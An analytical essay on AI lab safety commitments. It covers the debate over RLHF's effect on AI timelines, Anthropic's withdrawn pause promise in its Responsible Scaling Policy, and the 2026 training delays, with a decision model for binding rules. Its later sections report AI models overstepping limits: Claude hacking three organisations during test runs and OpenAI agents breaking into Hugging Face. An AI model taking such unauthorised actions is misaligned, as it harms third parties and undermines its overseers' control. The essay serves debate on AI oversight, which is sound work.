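They first disagreed about the $10 billion partly because they were counting different things. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, using a very broad definition. Once Christiano understood this, he was willing to accept that ChatGPT might have raised the total by 2 to 5 per cent. He thought not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building powerful AI and was worried about a race between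 Google and Microsoft.

One can estimate how far Christiano's work brought powerful AI forward by taking the time ChatGPT brought it forward and multiplying by the share of that effect that came from RLHF, then by the chance that RLHF would not have been ready in time without him. Habryka's middle figure for ChatGPT is 12 weeks. If half of the effect came from RLHF and the chance was one third, Christiano's work brought powerful AI forward by two weeks. With 2.5 weeks, a share of one tenth and the same chance, the result is about half a day. The figures of one third and one tenth are only illustrations, but reasonable people could hold either set of numbers, and the results differ by a factor of more than 20.

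Some evidence bears on the second number. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. A few weeks later, Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that behaved very badly with some users. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a commercial product. Others replied that Microsoft might simply have trained it badly. These arguments relied on guesses about Microsoft's methods, so Sydney's behavior did not settle the question.

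The third number is hard to estimate for another reason. Christiano expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have developed RLHF, or something equally good, without him. Habryka replied that Schulman was also concerned about safety, and might have stayed away from the work if someone had argued strongly that it would help to commercialise AI. The people who would replace a researcher may be open to the same arguments, so whether they would have done the work may depend partly on whether anyone would have tried to persuade them not to.

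Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was neutral. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of most science. He is right, but this applies to harm as well as benefit. If he gave safety researchers a useful method several months early, he may have given it to companies early too. He can claim an overall benefit only if those months helped safety researchers more than they helped companies.

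Christiano had an obvious interest in the answer because he was judging his own work. But he published his reasons in enough detail for critics to challenge them one by one, and he added numerical guesses after seeing how differently people had read the post. He judged future work separately, writing that more work on RLHF is not automatically good for safety and that researchers should be able to explain which important failure each new project would help to fix.

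## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to pause if its models became dangerously capable before it had safeguards to match. Rotblat, Hinton and Bengio had made no such promise. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, but delayed its next model in November anyway. People who follow the company disagree about whether it should have kept the promise and what it owes to those who believed it.

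### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's 2023 policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), consisted of if-then rules. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learnt. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level. Announcing its current policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards such advanced models would need.

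*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold. These thresholds resembled the trigger points in London's flood plan, but with a harsher penalty for being late.

The promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version had a much wider exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government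 to regulate.

Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle. But Anthropic had put the exception in a footnote, and many readers thought the company had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing level 3 protections. Stronger ones, such as security good enough to stop governments from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if its rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

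Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. Outside experts have to review a report only in narrow circumstances.

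### What Anthropic thought had worked

Before replacing the policy, Anthropic compared the policy's results with what it had hoped for in 2023. It had wanted the policy to push its staff to build safeguards in time and to encourage other companies to adopt similar rules. It had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade everyone that the danger was real, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the most demanding safeguards became necessary.

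The first two hopes largely came true, according to Anthropic. To meet the level 3 standard, its staff built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous questions and answers. The company began using all the level 3 protections in May 2025, at a manageable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, and they trace parts of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union to these policies. Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy, and what followed closely resembles it, though some of this might have happened without Anthropic.

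The other two hopes failed. Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but the tests were not good enough to show this. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before a trial ends.

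Anthropic used the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, but its doubt gave other companies and governments little reason to act. Governments moved slowly in any case, and American politics shifted its focus to economic growth and competition. The later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which concluded that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

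Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this option because doing so would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

Like an army debrief, this review compares what people intended with what happened. But Anthropic reviewed its own conduct, and some critics think it left out the important part it played in the failure to build agreement about the danger. They argue that nobody should have expected governments and rivals to agree before Anthropic had made a sacrifice to draw attention to the danger. In their view, a company that reached a threshold, admitted that nobody could measure the danger, and stopped might have persuaded more people than one that kept releasing models. Anthropic can reply that if it had stopped, it would have had no convincing evidence to show anyone.

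Other critics complain that the thresholds were obviously too vague all along. That is easier to see now than in 2023. When one critic made this complaint online, another reader asked for examples of anyone who had proposed clearer thresholds at the time, and nobody in the discussion gave any. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, wrote that he had never believed in the policy. Others were asked where he had predicted its failure and could not find a clear public forecast, although Oliver Habryka of LessWrong recalled him making such predictions to a room of 30 or more people in 2024. Yudkowsky may well have been right in advance, but without a written record, outsiders cannot tell exactly what he predicted or how confident he was.

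### A first draft or a broken promise

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023. He later joined Anthropic, pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on version 3.0. He regards the first policy as an early attempt at a new kind of rule, and thinks people should have expected it to change a great deal. He thinks people should judge each revision on its merits. He wants it to be hard to replace a good policy for bad reasons, but he doesn't want every policy to be hard to replace.

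He mainly argues that rigid rules distort effort, citing what he saw inside the company. The rule about misuse worked well because its target was difficult but achievable. Blocking dangerous requests required help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. The security rule had mixed results. Staff disagreed about what it required, and he worries that they concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights instead of making many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer in general.

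The next level worried Karnofsky most. Most people took the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models became capable enough, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach that point within two years. He saw no way for the company to be ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years. Everyone involved knew declaring that models had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed it, although he does not think Anthropic's judgments were unreasonable.

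This is a serious argument against the old rule. People make binding promises because they expect to be tempted later. Here the temptation moved from the decision to pause to the measurement that would trigger a pause, since a company that cannot break the rule can still conclude that it does not yet apply.

Karnofsky also thinks that pausing alone would have achieved little. Some rivals would have treated it as an opportunity. With the evidence so unclear, Anthropic would have looked alarmist, and people might have taken its next warning less seriously. He accepts that one company could be right to pause in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to make a promise. He wanted to change the rule early, because abandoning it once it became inconvenient would have set a worse example.

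He has a stake in the matter because he works for Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. That is a reason to want independent evidence about the pressure he describes, but it does not refute his argument about rigid rules.

Habryka accepts that a company should abandon a rule that does not work, but he thinks people should hold it to account for breaking its word. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that he should hold them to it. He argues that if Anthropic meant to pause only when its competitors had similar rules, it could have written that plainly. He thinks a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose remarks to him had been clear and consistent.

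Even if Karnofsky's arguments are all correct, they do not settle what Anthropic owes to people who relied on it. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing but still owes the friend an apology. If the friend had made expensive plans around the promise to attend, an explanation might not be enough. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

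Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is more concerned about later promises. No court enforces a voluntary policy, so it has force mainly because people will be angry if the company abandons it. He therefore rejects the idea that the angry reaction to version 3.0 shows why companies should avoid firm commitments. If critics stopped reacting, the next promise would be even weaker. He also recalls that many people once believed Anthropic would not advance the limits of AI capability, and that some made career decisions on that basis. When Anthropic did advance them, these people were told that it had never promised not to.

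Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the rule. But he no longer wants the company to call its plans commitments. He thinks it should say it "intends" to carry them out.

How much people relied on the promise is hard to establish. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of it. Habryka estimates that about 60 per cent of the talent and money in AI safety moved into work on dangerous-capability tests and the conditional promises they were meant to trigger. Others think this is too high, and a METR staff member denied that the organisation had drawn many people away from full-time technical safety research. Even a much lower share would mean that many people had planned around policies like Anthropic's, but it would not show how many of them would have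 chosen differently if the exception had been more prominent.

In 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policy against the charge that nobody could tell when the company would pause. He said the text made the conditions clear, and he thought there was a substantial chance that they would one day force a pause. He still says the conditions were clear, but adds that he did not claim Anthropic would never change them. He also says people should have less faith in such policies than before, because their success depended on governments turning them into law, which he now thinks is extremely unlikely.

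His distinction is accurate, but it gives little help to someone who wanted to know in 2023 what Anthropic would do. A clear line that the company can move shows outsiders its present policy, but they also needed to know how hard that policy would be to change.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more favourable after studying it. They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, but that would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about the risks. They prefer this third choice.

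They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have attracted far more criticism than publishing a worrying report. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Anthropic could have easily reassured them by promising a minimum amount of staff or money for its safety goals, or by requiring its board to approve the release of its most capable models.

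### When is it better to be bound?

None of these writers puts the disagreement into symbols, but a rough sketch makes it easier to see where they differ. A rule matters only when following it and using one's judgment at the time would lead to different choices. In those cases, let *q* be the chance that the rule is right, *L* the loss it then prevents, and *C* the cost of following it when it is wrong. Being bound is better if

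*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

which is the same as saying that *q* is greater than *C*/(*L* + *C*). Suppose a wrong decision to continue would cost 100 and an unnecessary pause would cost 25. The company should then bind itself if the rule is right more than one time in five. If an unnecessary pause would also cost 100, perhaps because a careless rival would take the lead, the rule has to be right more than half the time.

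Once others have relied on the promise, breaking it has a further cost, *R*. This includes the wrong done to them and the loss of trust in later promises. Keeping the rule is now better if

*q* × *L* + *R* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

With *L* and *C* both at 100 and *R* at 40, the company should keep the promise if *q* is above 0.3, although it should have made it only if *q* was above 0.5. So it can be right to keep a promise that was a mistake to make. If *q* is only 0.1, the company should break the promise, since keeping it gains 10 + 40 and loses 90. *R* is not a sunk cost, because the company incurs it only by breaking the promise. The company can reduce *R* by giving early notice and helping those who relied on the promise.

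| Who | Quantities in dispute | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | *q*, *L* and *C* | Rules written years ahead are often wrong, and one company's pause prevents little harm at a high cost |
| Hubinger | *L* | The rule prevents much less harm if governments do not extend it to other companies |
| Habryka | *R* | Staff presented the promise as binding, so breaking it should have a price |
| Mowshowitz | *q* and *R* | The company's later judgment will favour going ahead, and broken promises weaken new ones |
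| Williams and Freund | *L*, *C* and *R* | Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, falling behind is a real cost, and it now has to rebuild trust |

The sketch leaves out the pressure that Karnofsky describes, which does harm even if the company never reaches a threshold. It also treats *q* as a fixed number, but *q* depends on who makes the later judgment. If that person's fortune and reputation depend on continuing, they will reject the rule in many cases where it is right. Their disagreement with the rule is then weaker evidence against it than they are likely to think.

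A resolute chooser would give the promise weight even without *R*, because it was part of a plan. No one in the table needs that idea to make their case. Mowshowitz says that almost nobody wants Anthropic to stop merely because it once said it would. The people in the table disagree mostly about the harm a pause would prevent, the harm it would cause and what the company owes to others.

### The pauses of 2026

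Within months of dropping the promise, Anthropic had reasons to stop some of its work. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. At the end of August, it said it had halted hacking tests run with outside partners. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

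In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. He proposed three steps:

- companies should admit outside evaluators with the kind of access that employees have;
- democratic governments and the industry should together control the pace of development;
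- the United States should work with China on safety while still restricting exports of advanced chips.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and has begun working with such evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, written in December, Mowshowitz praises the commitment but reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators everything employees can see, because both have trade secrets to protect. This is an early sign of how a company can narrow a new promise once it has to carry it out.

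On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay in training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment than it had at the time. (Alignment means making a model act as people intend.) The company therefore moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

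At the same time, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model to make later ones more capable, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities research, will join them. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

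In February, Anthropic argued that it could not promise to stop alone because its rivals would overtake it. In November, it called for the whole industry to slow down and delayed its own next model without waiting for any rival to agree. The two positions are compatible, since a company can refuse to promise a pause of unknown length and later choose a short one. But the delay weakens any claim that slowing down at all would be too damaging for a leading company.

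### Does this vindicate judgment without a rule?

In April 2026, Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would use its competitors' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead whenever stopping would require a major sacrifice, however great the risk. He wrote that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made such a sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. He deserves credit for saying beforehand what would change his mind. But he did not say how long the pause had to be or how much Anthropic had to sacrifice, so his test has a zone of ambiguity much like the one in Anthropic's thresholds.

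The summer pause falls far short of the standard. It lasted only weeks, covered only some environments and tests, and followed the discovery that Claude had broken into other organisations. Even a company that cared only about its business would have had reason to stop and look for the fault.

A better candidate is Anthropic's delay in releasing a model called Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports that in October Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result. But delaying a release need not have stopped Anthropic from developing further models. The delay also began before Mowshowitz wrote his test, and the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own.

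The November delay postpones the start of a new model, which is closer to what the old promise covered. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, the delay could use up almost half that lead.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was such a large sacrifice. No outsider saw the original schedule, and only Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The company also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models ten days before it went public. It had already mentioned the delay in an investor filing on 26 October. Because a false statement in that filing could bring legal trouble, Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something.

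Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but this is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to do no harm. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major stock index was adding them, and careful investors already knew about the delay from the October filing.

So the November delay is some evidence against Mowshowitz's prediction, but it doesn't clearly pass his test. A company that would refuse any very expensive pause might still accept six weeks, especially when the public and possible regulators are watching it closely. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic extended the delay in January while a rival moved ahead.

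Whether judgment works better than a rule depends on the cases where the two disagree, so even a clear pass would not show that it does. The old rule might by now have required a far longer stop. One threshold in the current policy is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic used the same measure for the old policy's highest AI research threshold. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the speed-up came from AI.

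METR's estimate does not show that any model has reached the threshold, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with that of 2025 and looked at only one kind of task. But under the old policy, Anthropic's staff would now be arguing about whether a model had reached it. If they decided that one had, and Karnofsky was right about how long the required security would take, the company might have had to pause for years. Anthropic instead used its judgment, which led to a delay of six weeks. Nobody can say which is better without knowing how dangerous the next models are and what other companies would do during a long pause.

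Amodei's second essay will not reassure the people who fear the next models most. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls it a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei still rejects a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) maintains that AI can be built safely and adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei does not explain why Anthropic would notice in time. The promise sets no threshold for stopping, and nobody outside the company could tell whether Anthropic had kept it.

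Amodei still wants binding rules. He supports a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the same if-then form, but a law would apply to every frontier company in the country. This would lower *C*, because a company that paused would no longer lose ground to its American rivals. His proposal also addresses Williams and Freund's argument that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

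A law would not make the thresholds easier to measure. Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no specific values and would leave a qualified agency to set them. The agency would have the same unclear tests of biological knowledge as Anthropic, and companies would still have reasons to argue that their models were just below the thresholds. But a company that wanted to go ahead would no longer decide for itself whether it had reached them.

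Anthropic could try something similar before any law passes. It could write down now which security and alignment goals it has to meet before pretraining begins in January, and let its outside evaluators publish whether it met them.
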